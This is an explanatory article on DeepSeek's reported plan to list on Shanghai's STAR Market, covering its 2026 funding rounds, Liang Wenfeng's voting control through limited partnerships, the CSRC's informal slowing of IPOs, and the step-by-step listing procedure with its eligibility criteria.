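# DeepSeek's planned stock-market listing and China's 2026 slowdown in new listings

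## DeepSeek and how China controls share listings

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, in eastern China, that develops large language models and publishes them for anyone to download. In October 2026 it raised, by most reports, about 100 billion yuan (roughly $15 billion) from private investors. It is also reportedly preparing an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies. Over the same months the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), the national regulator that registers new listings and supervises the exchanges, slowed IPOs, and in November it reportedly told banks to pause them. The timing of any DeepSeek listing therefore depends heavily on officials who rarely explain such decisions in public.

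### From hedge fund project to AI company

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng and two classmates from Zhejiang University built around computer-driven trading. By 2021 Liang had begun buying Nvidia's graphics processors in bulk for an AI project, and he reportedly had 10,000 of the A100 model before the United States restricted sales of such chips to China. In April 2023 High-Flyer announced a research effort aimed at artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people in all kinds of intellectual work. On 17 July 2023 it spun the effort off as a company, DeepSeek, with Liang as chief executive.

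DeepSeek relied on High-Flyer's money for almost three years, until its first outside funding round closed in June 2026. This was partly by choice, as DeepSeek said in 2024 that it was concentrating on research and had no immediate plans to commercialise it. Venture capital firms had also hesitated, because they profit by selling their stakes and doubted they could do so soon. Liang himself holds the controlling stake, although people often describe DeepSeek as a High-Flyer subsidiary. In July 2026 he still held more than three-quarters of the company through two limited partnerships, so for the company's part, the decision to list is largely his.

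DeepSeek became known for its open-weight models. A model's weights are the billions of numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. When the company released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, Nvidia's share price fell by more than a sixth in a day because investors doubted that good AI would need so much expensive hardware. R1 and DeepSeek's main language models since then carry the MIT licence, which lets anyone use them commercially for free.

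As of early December 2026, DeepSeek's latest model is V4.1-Flash-1017, released on 17 October. TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026) reports gains in reasoning, coding, visual understanding and agent tasks, which are jobs a model carries out over many steps. The update refines V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek (2026) introduced on 10 September as the smallest model of a new design. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters but keeps running costs down by using only 8 billion at a time to process a request and 16 billion to generate the answer. DeepSeek found it good enough to replace the older and larger V4-Pro, and since 14 September has sent V4-Pro customers' requests to V4.1-Flash until a V4.1-Pro is ready. DeepSeek's release list (2026) does not yet include V4.1-Pro.

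The October model handled 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) in the week of 23 to 29 November on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. It ranked first there for the sixth week running, according to 钛媒体's *【数智周报】DeepSeek开源华为昇腾平台生产级推理代码*, a weekly digest from a Chinese technology news site. This usage is a poor guide to DeepSeek's income because other companies can host an open-weight model and charge for it themselves, and DeepSeek's own prices are low. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续*, a report for the business news outlet Yicai, gave the September price as 4 yuan per million output tokens off-peak and 8 yuan at peak.

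DeepSeek has since put a condition on releasing its model weights. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) describes a risk policy of 3 December under which the company continues to release open weights but sorts each new model by how it compares with the strongest existing ones. A model that matches or beats the best open-weight model in a risk area such as cyberattacks needs approval from an internal ethics committee before its weights are released, and DeepSeek will not release it if the remaining risk is unacceptable. Anyone buying shares would want to know how often that will happen, since competitors cannot resell a model that is available only through DeepSeek's own paid service.

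### What an IPO would do for DeepSeek

In an IPO a company usually creates new shares, sells them and keeps the proceeds. Suppose it has 900 million shares and sells 100 million new ones at 50 yuan each. It receives 5 billion yuan, less fees, and at that price the whole company is worth 50 billion. An investor who owned 10% before the sale owns 9% after it. That investor gets no cash on the day, but the stake now has a daily market price and many possible buyers once any lock-up (a period in which a shareholder may not sell) ends. In 2023, venture capital firms could not see such an exit in DeepSeek.

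Employees are in much the same position as early investors. AI companies pay researchers partly in shares or options, and an option on a private company is hard to turn into money. A rival that plans to list can make a more convincing offer. ByteDance and Xiaomi have hired researchers away from DeepSeek, according to *新股消息* (2026), an item on the Chinese financial portal 金融界. It put DeepSeek's staff at about 300 in September, with another 150 posts open. In a company that small, a few departures can stall a project. *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush* (Gordon, 2026) cited reports that DeepSeek decided to raise outside money because it needed to keep staff.

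Gordon's article, written for Fortune in July, went further and argued that DeepSeek does not really need external funds because High-Flyer could pay for years of research. That was reasonable in 2024 but looks weaker now. High-Flyer managed about $10 billion at the end of 2025, but a fund manager's assets belong mostly to its clients, and its own money comes from fees and its own investments. The October round alone exceeded $10 billion. The September item on 金融界 listed computing infrastructure, model development, hiring and retention as uses for the new capital. Bloomberg reported the same month that DeepSeek was planning a data centre in Inner Mongolia with 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. A hedge fund's fees cannot comfortably cover spending on that scale.

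Private investors have now supplied much of the money, though, and with 100 billion yuan newly raised, DeepSeek can probably wait to list. An IPO would still give staff and backers a market where they can sell their shares, and would make it easier to raise money from a wide pool of investors each time a new generation of models needs more chips. But a listed company has to publish audited accounts, name its large shareholders and describe its risks, none of which DeepSeek has ever had to do. Public shareholders might also ask why it lets competitors run its best models for free.

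The choice of Shanghai fits a pattern Gordon described, in which companies that Beijing regards as national champions tend to list on the mainland first. These companies lead their field or replace technology that US export controls keep out. The graphics-processor designer Moore Threads listed there in December 2025, and the memory-chip maker CXMT followed in July 2026 with an $8 billion offering. One of DeepSeek's funds has already invested in STAR Market IPOs, putting about 175 million yuan into CXMT's and 141 million into that of the robot maker Unitree, according to the same item on 金融界. Hong Kong, where the AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed in January 2026, gives better access to foreign investors, but a mainland company needs the CSRC's clearance to list there too.

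### Who decides whether a company may list

Mainland China has three stock exchanges, in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing. For decades the CSRC chose which companies could sell shares to the public. Its reviewers looked at a company's profits and prospects as well as its paperwork, and applicants could wait years. The STAR Market, a board that opened in July 2019, can admit companies that have never made a profit. It also introduced the registration-based system, under which the exchange reviews an application and the CSRC then registers it. The CSRC extended this system to every mainland board in February 2023.

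A securities firm prepares the company to operate as a listed business and submits its application to the exchange. If the exchange accepts it, exchange staff send the company written questions, often in several rounds, and a committee at the exchange votes on the answers. The file then goes to the CSRC, which registers the offering or refuses to. The company can set a price and sell shares only after the CSRC registers the offering.

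China's registration system leaves more to officials than the American one does. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission checks that a company has made the required disclosures and leaves investors to judge the shares. In China, the exchange considers whether the company's business is the kind its listing board was set up for, and the CSRC considers whether it fits national industrial policy. The exchange is not independent of the CSRC, which appoints and removes its general manager.

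DeepSeek should have little trouble with either of those tests. It works in a field that the government wants to promote, and it has moved part of its service onto Chinese hardware. 钛媒体 reported that the software DeepSeek published in early December for Huawei's Ascend chips already carries large volumes of V4.1 Flash traffic. If officials hold back a DeepSeek listing, the likelier reasons are market conditions or doubts about particular figures in its accounts.

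The written rules set conditions and deadlines for individual applications, but contain very little about how many companies should list in a given month. The CSRC has always cared about that number because new shares compete with existing ones for investors' money, small investors do much of the trading on mainland exchanges, and a falling market brings pressure on the regulator to stop adding supply. In July 2015, during a crash, the authorities halted IPOs for about four months. In August 2023, half a year after the registration-based system had reached every board, the CSRC announced that it would temporarily slow the pace of IPOs. Mainland IPOs fell from more than 300 that year to about 100 in 2024, with the new system still in force.

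The CSRC announced that last slowdown openly. Often it instead uses window guidance, the informal and usually unpublished instructions that Chinese regulators give to banks or companies. The term comes from Japan, where the central bank once used such guidance to tell commercial banks how much to lend. An official might tell a securities firm that this is a bad month to submit an application. The same officials will review applications from dozens of the firm's other clients, so it takes the advice. Because no refusal is recorded, the company has nothing to appeal. Outsiders can't tell whether officials discouraged the application or the company hasn't finished it.

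Officials can use the same discretion to speed up a listing. In 2025, Moore Threads began trading little more than five months after its application was accepted, which is quick by mainland standards. A general slowdown therefore may not delay a company that the government particularly wants to see listed, and DeepSeek may well be one.

### Why the reports rest on unnamed people

A private company in China does not have to disclose that it is considering an IPO. The first official record normally appears when a securities firm registers its preparatory work with a local office of the CSRC. Bankers, accountants, investors and employees who know about the plans before then usually owe the company confidentiality. When V4.1-Flash came out on 10 September, DeepSeek had not publicly responded to the reports about its fundraising or its listing, as 刘 noted in the first of the two Yicai articles.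 Window guidance is even harder to document, since much of its usefulness comes from leaving no written record.

The story comes from journalists quoting unnamed sources, and other outlets have repeated it many times. On 9 September Reuters reported that DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities, a large Chinese investment bank, to prepare a STAR Market listing. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026) and 金融界's *DeepSeek据报筹备科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调* (2026) both repeated the report within hours, crediting Reuters. The other 金融界 item that day gave much the same facts but credited a post on the messaging service WeChat. All of these articles may rest on a single set of sources, so their number is not good evidence that the story is true. The July reports were somewhat better supported. Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek IPO looms as it chases a $71bn valuation*, traced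 them to Bloomberg, the Financial Times and The Information, although these differed on how much money DeepSeek was seeking.

Such differences are common even when the event is real. In October, reports of the second funding round ranged from at least $12 billion to as much as $15 billion, while Chinese outlets wrote of 100 billion yuan (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*). China's company registry showed in November that DeepSeek's registered capital had risen by about 21%, to 19.9 million yuan, and *#DeepSeek 新聞*, a running file of stories on the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網, counted 31 partners in the round. Registered capital is a nominal figure, so the entry confirms that new shareholders came in but doesn't show what they paid.

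Readers should be able to tell from the wording of a claim about DeepSeek what kind of evidence supports it. "Reuters reported that DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities" means that Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and the claim is credited to Reuters even if other outlets repeated it. Claims stated without attribution, such as the one about registered capital, come from a public record or an announcement by the company or the regulator.

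## The second funding round and what investors received

DeepSeek raised about 156.5 billion yuan in its June and October rounds, including about 20 billion from Liang himself. The rounds also determined who can vote, who can sell shares and what price the public will compare an IPO with, so they affect how much DeepSeek needs to list.

### The June round

The first round raised more than 50 billion yuan, or about $7.4 billion (Li, *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*, 2026). Later accounts put it at about 51 billion. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) lists the main contributions as about 20 billion from Liang, 10 billion from WeChat's owner Tencent, and 5 billion from the battery maker CATL and its affiliates. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state vehicle, put in about 980 million. Liang was the largest investor, and outsiders supplied about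 31 billion in total.

Reports differed on DeepSeek's valuation. Li put it at more than $50 billion, or about 340 billion yuan. Yicai's *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？31家出资方浮出水面* (2026) put it at about 330 billion, other reports at 350 to 400 billion, and one at about 450 billion. In July, the company registry listed the state fund's stake as about 0.28%. If the fund paid 980 million yuan for that stake, DeepSeek was worth about 350 billion. The other outside investors put in about 30 billion for 8.52%, held through a partnership, which implies nearly the same valuation. At 450 billion, the state fund would have received only 0.22%. The valuation was therefore probably about 350 billion post-money, meaning that it includes the cash investors had just put in.

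### Who can vote and who can sell

Gordon, citing The Information, wrote that commercial investors in the June round, such as Tencent, JD.com and CATL, accepted a five-year lock-up and no voting rights. The state fund bought its shares directly, with voting rights and no lock-up.

DeepSeek used a limited partnership to keep voting rights from commercial investors. Limited partners put in money and share the gains, while a general partner makes the decisions, including how to vote any shares the partnership owns. Tencent and the other investors became limited partners in Hangzhou Chengli, which holds the DeepSeek shares. Its general partner is Hangzhou Chengce, a consulting company 99% owned by Liang. DeepSeek repeated the arrangement in the second round with a new partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan. The general partner needs to put in hardly any money. Chengce's share of Chengyan fell from 83.33%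 to 0.0001% when the investors came in, according to 郑, but it still runs the partnership.

This gives Liang a larger share of the votes than of the equity. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, cited an estimate that his own stake was 67.42% after the second round. He also controls the votes of the two partnerships, which hold roughly another 24%, so he has about 92% of the votes in total. Chinese company law requires a two-thirds majority to amend a company's articles or increase its capital. If DeepSeek sold a tenth of its enlarged share capital in an IPO, Liang's own stake would fall to about 61%, but he would still have more than 80% of the votes as long as the partnerships stayed in place.

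The state fund owns well under 1% of the company, so its votes have little influence by comparison. Its exemption from the five-year lock-up is probably more valuable, because after an IPO it could sell as soon as the statutory lock-up ended.

In an ordinary venture deal, investors push for a listing because their funds have to return money to their own backers after some years. Chinese funds also often obtain the right to sell their shares back if the company has not listed by an agreed date. Nobody has reported such a right at DeepSeek, and its commercial investors cannot vote for a listing either. How much they want one depends on when the five-year restriction on selling starts, which Gordon does not specify. If it starts at the investment, Tencent cannot sell its June shares until mid-2031, whether DeepSeek lists in 2027 or 2030. If it starts at the IPO, each month of delay postpones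 the exit by a month, and investors would want DeepSeek to list soon.

Second-round investors again have no votes, 郑 reports, but it is unclear whether they also accepted the five-year lock-up. They had little power to refuse it. STAR Market Daily's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026) reports that some asked for better terms through their fund managers and learned that there was no room to negotiate. DeepSeek gave them little information about itself. It also vetted the investors behind each fund and rejected one that several managers had hoped to bring in. DeepSeek lost some potential investment because of the structure. At least one state-backed investor stayed out because its own rules did not let it invest through such a partnership, and others decided to wait after adding taxes and fees to the price.

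### From the July launch to the November registry entry

DeepSeek began the second round in mid-July, about a month after closing the first. It was seeking a pre-money valuation (the agreed value of a company before new investment) of at least 480 billion yuan, according to the Bloomberg story *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). Fan and Li reported that it wanted to raise at least 10 billion yuan, while Bloomberg later described the initial target as about 50 billion. The smaller number was probably a minimum.

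By 25 July DeepSeek had paused the round. It told some prospective investors verbally that they would not be signing in the next few days, though they had expected to. That week a purported transcript of Liang's remarks to investors during the first round had spread online, in which he supposedly discussed China's reliance on Nvidia chips and its persistent lag behind the United States in AI. Bloomberg had not verified the transcript, but its sources attributed the pause partly to Liang's frustration that such remarks were online. A prospectus would reveal far more about DeepSeek than the transcript did, so his reaction is a small reason to doubt that he will enjoy running a listed company.

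The pause was short. Hangzhou Chengyan, the partnership for the new investors, was set up in August, according to Yicai. On 6 October Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek was close to securing at least 80 billion yuan, and that signed term sheets could bring the total to nearly 100 billion. A term sheet sets out a deal's main terms before the parties sign a binding contract. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly nears $12 billion funding round backed by Tencent and CATL* (2026) summarized the Bloomberg report.

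DeepSeek could double its target because demand was strong. The Information also reported that DeepSeek wanted to raise more because the prices of Nvidia's best chips kept rising and it wanted protection in case the AI boom proved to be a bubble. Both reasons appear in a Chinese summary, 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026).

Reports on 22 October conflicted over whether the round was complete. The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepSeek had completed a $15 billion round, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). The Information also called it complete, according to 金融界's *曝DeepSeek第二轮融资1055亿元* (2026). Reuters reported that DeepSeek was still finalising the deal, expected to close it within days and might still change the terms (China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026)). After the term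 sheets, investors sign binding contracts, then pay, and then the company registry is updated. A source might call the round complete at any of these points, so all three reports may have been describing the same situation.

By 19 November the registry showed Hangzhou Chengyan as a shareholder with 17.265%. For the purposes of a listing, the round has therefore closed, because the new investors now own their shares, though they may not yet have paid in full. DeepSeek had still not disclosed the amount on 20 November, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

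### Checking the reported amounts

The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, published on 30 October, gives the most detailed figures. Chinese summaries of it put the total at 105.5 billion yuan and the post-money valuation at 615.5 billion. The registry entry three weeks later provides a check on the total. Tencent holds 9.5653% of Hangzhou Chengyan and reportedly paid 10 billion yuan, which implies that the whole partnership raised about 104.5 billion. By the same calculation, the venture capital firm Monolith paid 7.5 billion and the private equity firm Boyu 3.5 billion, exactly the amounts The Information had reported.

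That leaves about 1 billion yuan, and the state AI fund reportedly invested 1 billion again. The fund is not among Chengyan's partners. DeepSeek's new shares amount to 17.43% of the company, 0.16 percentage points more than Chengyan owns, which is about what 1 billion yuan would have bought. The fund therefore probably invested directly for a second time, and may have kept its special terms.

The table combines the reported June contributions with the second-round amounts calculated from the registry. The stakes account for the dilution of the June shares.

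| Investor | June round (billion yuan) | Second round (billion yuan) | Approximate stake in DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 10 | 10 | 4.0% |
| CATL and affiliates | 5 | 10 | 2.8% |
| Monolith | 3 | 7.5 | 1.9% |
| China Mobile | none | 8 | 1.3% |
| CITIC Securities | none | 8 | 1.3% |
| Fund linked to China Life | none | 5 | 0.8% |
| National AI fund | 1 | 1 | 0.4% |

CITIC Securities, the bank reportedly preparing the IPO, is also a shareholder and will profit if the shares do well. State-owned investors supplied 27% of the second round, compared with 2% of the first, according to 智东西's summary. Apart from the AI fund, they invested through the partnership and have no votes. The state therefore has hardly more formal say in how Liang runs DeepSeek, although it now has much more money invested.

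Many more companies have an interest in the outcome than the registry shows. The memory-chip maker CXMT is on The Information's list of investors but not among Chengyan's 31 outside partners, so it presumably invested through another investor's fund. STAR Market Daily found that Monolith's fund alone took money from 13 listed companies, including the video platform Bilibili and the bubble-tea chain Mixue.

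### How much of the company the new money bought

New investors' share of a company equals the money they put in divided by the post-money valuation, which is the pre-money valuation plus that money. In rounded figures, DeepSeek's pre-money valuation is 500 billion yuan and the new money is 100 billion, so the post-money valuation is 600 billion and the new investors own 100/600 of the company, or 16.7%. Existing shareholders keep five-sixths of their earlier percentage, so a 6% stake becomes 5%. That stake is still worth 30 billion yuan because the company now has another 100 billion in cash.

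The answer changes with the valuation and the amount raised:

| Pre-money (billion yuan) | New money | Post-money | New investors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 550 | 9.1% |
| 500 | 100 | 600 | 16.7% |
| 480 | 100 | 580 | 17.2% |
| 400 | 100 | 500 | 20.0% |
| 500 | 105.5 | 605.5 | 17.4% |
| 510 | 105.5 | 615.5 | 17.1% |

As the 400 billion row shows, anyone who mistakes a post-money figure of 500 billion for a pre-money one will calculate the new investors' share as 16.7% when it is really 20%. Raising 100 billion instead of the original 50 billion reduced the existing owners' share by a further seven to eight percentage points.

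The registry's 17.4% fits a pre-money valuation of 500 billion and a post-money valuation of about 605.5 billion. The press figure of 615.5 billion is 10 billion higher. I have found no explanation for the gap, but it is too small to affect much. Based on the registry's numbers, DeepSeek's share price rose a little over 40% between June and the autumn, so Tencent's first 10 billion yuan had become about 14 billion on paper.

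Investors in an IPO would probably start from the same valuation, 605.5 billion yuan. If DeepSeek sold new shares at that valuation equal to 10% of the enlarged company, it would raise about 67 billion yuan, or roughly $10 billion, which is more than CXMT's $8 billion offering in July. The CSRC would have to treat a sale of that size as exceptional, particularly in months when it was trying to limit the supply of new shares.

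### A gigawatt of computing

DeepSeek is likely to spend much of the money on computing. In late July Bloomberg reported that the company planned to add 1 gigawatt of capacity, about the electrical output of a large nuclear reactor, in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia about 350 kilometres north-west of Beijing. DeepSeek would build part of the capacity itself and lease the rest, and wanted at least some of it running by the end of 2027 or early 2028, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026). A site of that size would be far larger than any site a Chinese company was then operating, although American companies were already planning sites of 3 and 5 gigawatts.

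The sources were anonymous, but a DeepSeek job advert supports their account. It offered data-centre planners the chance to work on infrastructure from megawatt to gigawatt scale. The choice of chips was still unclear in July, but the later report of 160,000 Huawei processors for Inner Mongolia suggests that much of the hardware will be Chinese, even if rising Nvidia prices were one reason for the larger round.

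None of these reports gives a budget. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in August 2025 that a gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, most of it for Nvidia's equipment. DeepSeek would probably pay less for a site with Huawei chips, and leasing spreads the cost over several years. But its two rounds total only about $23 billion, and it also has to pay for research and staff. The money could cover the early stages of the Ulanqab plan, but probably not a full gigawatt that DeepSeek owned outright.

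### Whether the round brings a listing closer

DeepSeek arguably has little reason to hurry its listing now. It raised twice what it first sought, partly as insurance against a fall in the AI market. Its commercial investors cannot force a listing, and according to Yicai, Liang once said that he was in no rush to list and did not see it as the goal. Fan and Li report that managers also told prospective investors that groundbreaking research would come before short-term commercialisation. Public shareholders might accept that priority less readily than Tencent has.

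Companies often raise a large private round shortly before an IPO to set a recent price for the shares and bring in well-known shareholders whose presence reassures later buyers. DeepSeek's behaviour fits this pattern quite well. Bloomberg reported in October, according to TechNode's summary, that the company planned to restructure after the round to prepare for an IPO in early 2027. The Wall Street Journal also described work on the listing as speeding up once the money was in. DeepSeek also hired its first chief financial officer in late September, a job that matters much more to a company about to publish audited accounts.

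The evidence that DeepSeek still wants to list is stronger than the evidence that it has lost interest, since nearly all the reports of preparation date from after it decided to raise more money. The cash matters mainly if officials delay the listing. A company running short of money might have to accept a lower price or list in Hong Kong, but DeepSeek can keep its application ready for a year or so and keep building. Its need for money from a listing should grow again in 2027 and 2028, when it has to fill the Ulanqab site with chips.

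## The steps of a STAR Market listing

A company that begins the formal process in December 2026 could start trading in Shanghai in about August 2027, if officials handled it as quickly as the fastest large applicants of 2026. The written deadlines are short, but delays come mostly from the company's own preparation and from the many events that pause those deadlines.

Most of the procedure comes from the CSRC's 2023 measures on registering IPOs (*首次公开发行股票注册管理办法*) and the Shanghai Stock Exchange's review rules. The review times below follow the exchange's 2024 consultation draft of those rules. The sponsor is the securities firm that prepares the company for listing and vouches for its application.

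| Step | Who acts | How long | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion to a joint-stock company | Company and shareholders | No fixed period, often a few months | New legal form in the company registry |
| Tutoring | Sponsor, under a local CSRC office | At least three months in principle | Registration and progress reports |
| Confidential pre-review (optional) | Exchange staff | No fixed period | Nothing until the formal application |
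| Application and acceptance | Sponsor, then exchange | Five working days | Draft prospectus, audit report, legal opinion |
| Written questions | Exchange staff and company | First questions within 20 working days | Questions and answers |
| Listing committee | Five committee members | One meeting, with one possible deferral | Members, their questions, the result |
| Registration | CSRC | 20 working days | The decision |
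| Pricing and trading | Company, banks, investors | Within a year of registration | Final prospectus and price |

### Before the application

Only a joint-stock company can sell shares to the public, and DeepSeek began as a limited company. To convert, a company divides its net assets into equal shares, and its shareholders adopt new articles of association and elect a board. Liang controls about 92% of DeepSeek's votes, so no other shareholder can block the conversion.

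Preparing the accounts is harder. The CSRC requires three years of continuous operation before an IPO, and it counts a company's years as a limited company only if the company converts into a joint-stock company at the book value of its net assets. DeepSeek turned three in July 2026, but the three-year period would restart if it revalued its assets for the conversion. Its accountants therefore have to establish the book value of its assets and liabilities, including whatever High-Flyer supplied in the early years.

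The sponsor then registers the tutoring with the CSRC's local office, which is the Zhejiang office for a Hangzhou company. The sponsor trains directors and major shareholders in their legal duties and brings the company's governance, accounting and internal controls up to the standard of a listed company. Under the CSRC's 2021 tutoring rules, at least two qualified sponsor representatives must work on the tutoring, and the reports are published on a public website. The CSRC reissued the rules in March 2024.

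Tutoring must last at least three months, and a company that does not apply within 12 months of the final sign-off has to repeat it, according to 徐's *證監會規範IPO輔導環節*. Before signing off, local officials visit the company, interview people and check a sample of the sponsor's working papers. They judge how well the sponsor did the tutoring, but not whether the company qualifies to list. Tutoring can stall if officials find weak controls, and it often takes longer than three months. The chip designer MetaX needed about seven months, from November 2024 to June 2025, and Moore Threads had reached the sign-off stage after about five, according to Yicai's *Chinese AI Chip Firms MetaX, Moore Threads See IPO Plans Move Forward*.

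A company can also ask for a confidential review before it formally applies. The Shanghai Stock Exchange proposed this in June 2025, in its *上海证券交易所发行上市审核规则适用指引第7号*, for companies that would be seriously harmed by early disclosure of their technology or listing plans. Exchange staff question the company much as they would in a formal review, then give an opinion that does not bind them later. When the company formally applies, it publishes the earlier questions and answers. If it has updated its documents accordingly and nothing important has changed, the exchange may ask no further questions.

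DeepSeek would have a good case for a pre-review. Its prospectus would describe its chips and research plans, and it paused its second funding round after a purported transcript of Liang's remarks spread online. But a pre-review would make its progress hard to follow. Outsiders might see nothing for months after the tutoring ended, and they couldn't tell whether a pre-review was under way or officials had told the sponsor to wait.

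### From application to registration

The company's board and shareholders first approve the size of the offering and how the money will be used. The sponsor then files the documents online, and the exchange has five working days to accept them. If the documents are incomplete, the company normally has up to 30 working days to fix them. The company publishes its draft prospectus, without a price, on the day the exchange accepts the documents. That would probably be the first time the public saw DeepSeek's audited revenue.

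The draft rules give the exchange few reasons to refuse a complete application. It can refuse one if the CSRC has barred the company, its managers or its advisers from the market, for example, but not because share prices are falling. It must also accept applications in the order they arrive. Mainland exchanges accepted only six applications between July and early November 2026, according to Yicai's *China’s IPO Market Cools in Second Half Amid Tighter Scrutiny*. Unless the exchanges were ignoring the procedure, most of the decline in accepted applications must have come from companies that had not yet filed, when officials could still tell a sponsor to wait.

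Exchange staff send their first written questions within 20 working days of acceptance. They may ask about anything that affects the company's eligibility or its disclosures, and they can send more questions within ten working days of each reply. The exchange and the CSRC together have three months, and the company has another three to answer, so under the rules a review lasts at most six months.

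However, the limits exclude time spent on inspections at the company, special checks by the sponsor, consultations with the exchange's technology committee and requests for guidance from higher authorities. The CSRC's measures require the exchange to report major sensitive matters, cases without precedent and major public controversies to the CSRC. DeepSeek's application could easily fall into all three categories, so officials could hold it for months without missing a deadline.

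The exchange also pauses its review if a company's financial statements expire. Statements stay valid for six months after the period they cover, with an extension of up to three months in special cases. If the company takes more than three months to supply new ones, the exchange ends the review. Companies can leave state and commercial secrets out of their published answers if the exchange agrees. DeepSeek might use that exemption for details of its computing clusters.

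When staff have no more questions, five members of the listing committee meet to consider the staff's report. They can question the company's representatives in person and can defer a decision once, for up to two months. The committees seldom reject a company. According to Yicai, they approved 138 of the 143 companies they considered in 2026 up to early November. Weak applicants usually withdraw earlier, so an application is more likely to stall during the staff's questions than at the committee meeting.

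The file then goes to the CSRC, which has 20 working days to register the offering or refuse. It can ask the exchange to put further questions to the company, which pauses the 20-day period, or return the file for more review, which restarts it. After a refusal, the company must wait six months before applying again.

A registration lasts for a year, and under the CSRC's measures the company decides when in that year to sell its shares. Its banks collect bids from institutional investors, set a price and allot the shares. Moore Threads took about five weeks from registration on 30 October 2025 to its first day of trading on 5 December. Between registration and trading, the CSRC can still order a company to postpone if something happens that might affect its eligibility.

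### The financial routes onto the board

The exchange's June 2026 draft on eligible companies lists artificial intelligence as one of the STAR Market's fields. DeepSeek also has to meet one of the five financial standards in the STAR Market's 2019 listing rules. All five use the market value expected at the IPO.

| Route | Minimum market value (yuan) | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | 1 billion | Two profitable years totalling 50 million, or one profitable year with revenue of 100 million |
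| Revenue and research | 1.5 billion | Revenue of 200 million, and research spending of at least 15% of revenue over three years |
| Revenue and cash flow | 2 billion | Revenue of 300 million, and operating cash flow of 100 million over three years |
| Revenue alone | 3 billion | Revenue of 300 million |
| Fifth listing standard | 4 billion | No revenue test, but a large potential market, official approvals and technical progress |

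China Securities Journal (2026) reported that the STAR Market had 611 listed companies by late July 2026. When they listed, 63 of them had no profit, and only 24 had used the fifth standard. Most of those 24 develop drugs. A drug developer can cite clinical trials as proof of progress long before it sells anything, but AI companies had no such agreed measure.

The CSRC decided in June 2025 to open the fifth standard to AI, commercial spaceflight and low-altitude aviation, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *《上海证券交易所发行上市审核规则适用指引第10号》起草说明*. In June 2026 the exchange published the detailed criteria for large-model developers. Officials presented the change at the Lujiazui Forum, a yearly finance conference in Shanghai. Bankers quoted by China Securities Journal welcomed it because model developers spend heavily on research long before they earn a profit, and because mainland investors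 had few AI companies to invest in.

The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *上海证券交易所发行上市审核规则适用指引第10号* contains the criteria. It does not repeat the floor of 4 billion yuan, about $590 million, but refers to the clause of the listing rules that sets it. The main business has to be developing large models, providing model services or building applications. The company must also have a clear technical lead and major research results, or be leading a national AI project. As evidence it can cite:

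- the size, performance, robustness and safety of its models
- advances in areas such as agents and multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text
- its rankings over the past year in leading Chinese and foreign evaluations
- its ability to obtain data and keep improving its models

When the company applies, it must already have at least one model on the market and in use at scale. The exchange looks at the number of users, recent calls to the model and download rankings in the main AI communities, which are measures that suit a developer of popular open-weight models.

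The commercial tests are looser. A company needs a clear target market with large potential and definite plans for making money, and its prospects must not be plainly inadequate. The exchange also gives weight to backing from experienced professional investors, which DeepSeek now has. None of these tests requires a particular level of revenue, so low prices alone would not disqualify DeepSeek.

DeepSeek also has to comply with rules on security, data, intellectual property and technology exports, which may bring harder questions. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had used output from OpenAI's models for training, and exchange staff could ask DeepSeek to respond in writing.

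DeepSeek may not need the fifth standard. Its valuation is far above every minimum in the table, so it could use the revenue-alone route if its latest annual revenue reached 300 million yuan, or about $44 million. At its September peak price of 8 yuan per million output tokens, it would have to sell 37.5 trillion output tokens to earn that much. Even if DeepSeek earned that price on only a small part of the 100 trillion tokens that OpenRouter counted in one November week, it seems it could easily reach 300 million yuan a year.

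### The rules most likely to affect DeepSeek

The three-year operating requirement should no longer be an obstacle if the company converts at book value. The CSRC also requires audited accounts for the latest three years. DeepSeek began in July 2023, so its first three full calendar years will be 2024 to 2026, which is a good reason to apply in spring 2027 rather than earlier.

To list on the STAR Market, a company must not have had a change of controller in the past two years. Liang has controlled DeepSeek throughout that time. The company's business, directors, senior managers and core technical staff must also have been stable, with no major harmful change. The researchers who left for ByteDance and Xiaomi matter to this requirement if any of them counted as core staff. Losing one well-known researcher would probably lead to questions but not to a refusal.

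Unequal voting rights look like less of a problem than the structure of the funding rounds might suggest. The STAR Market allows shares with up to ten votes each if the company creates them before it lists and expects to be worth at least 10 billion yuan, or 5 billion yuan with revenue of 500 million. Liang doesn't need such shares because he would keep a majority after an IPO, and the investors' partnerships hold shares with ordinary votes. Exchange staff will want to know who the investors in those partnerships are, and the sponsor could need some time to trace them because so many funds are involved.

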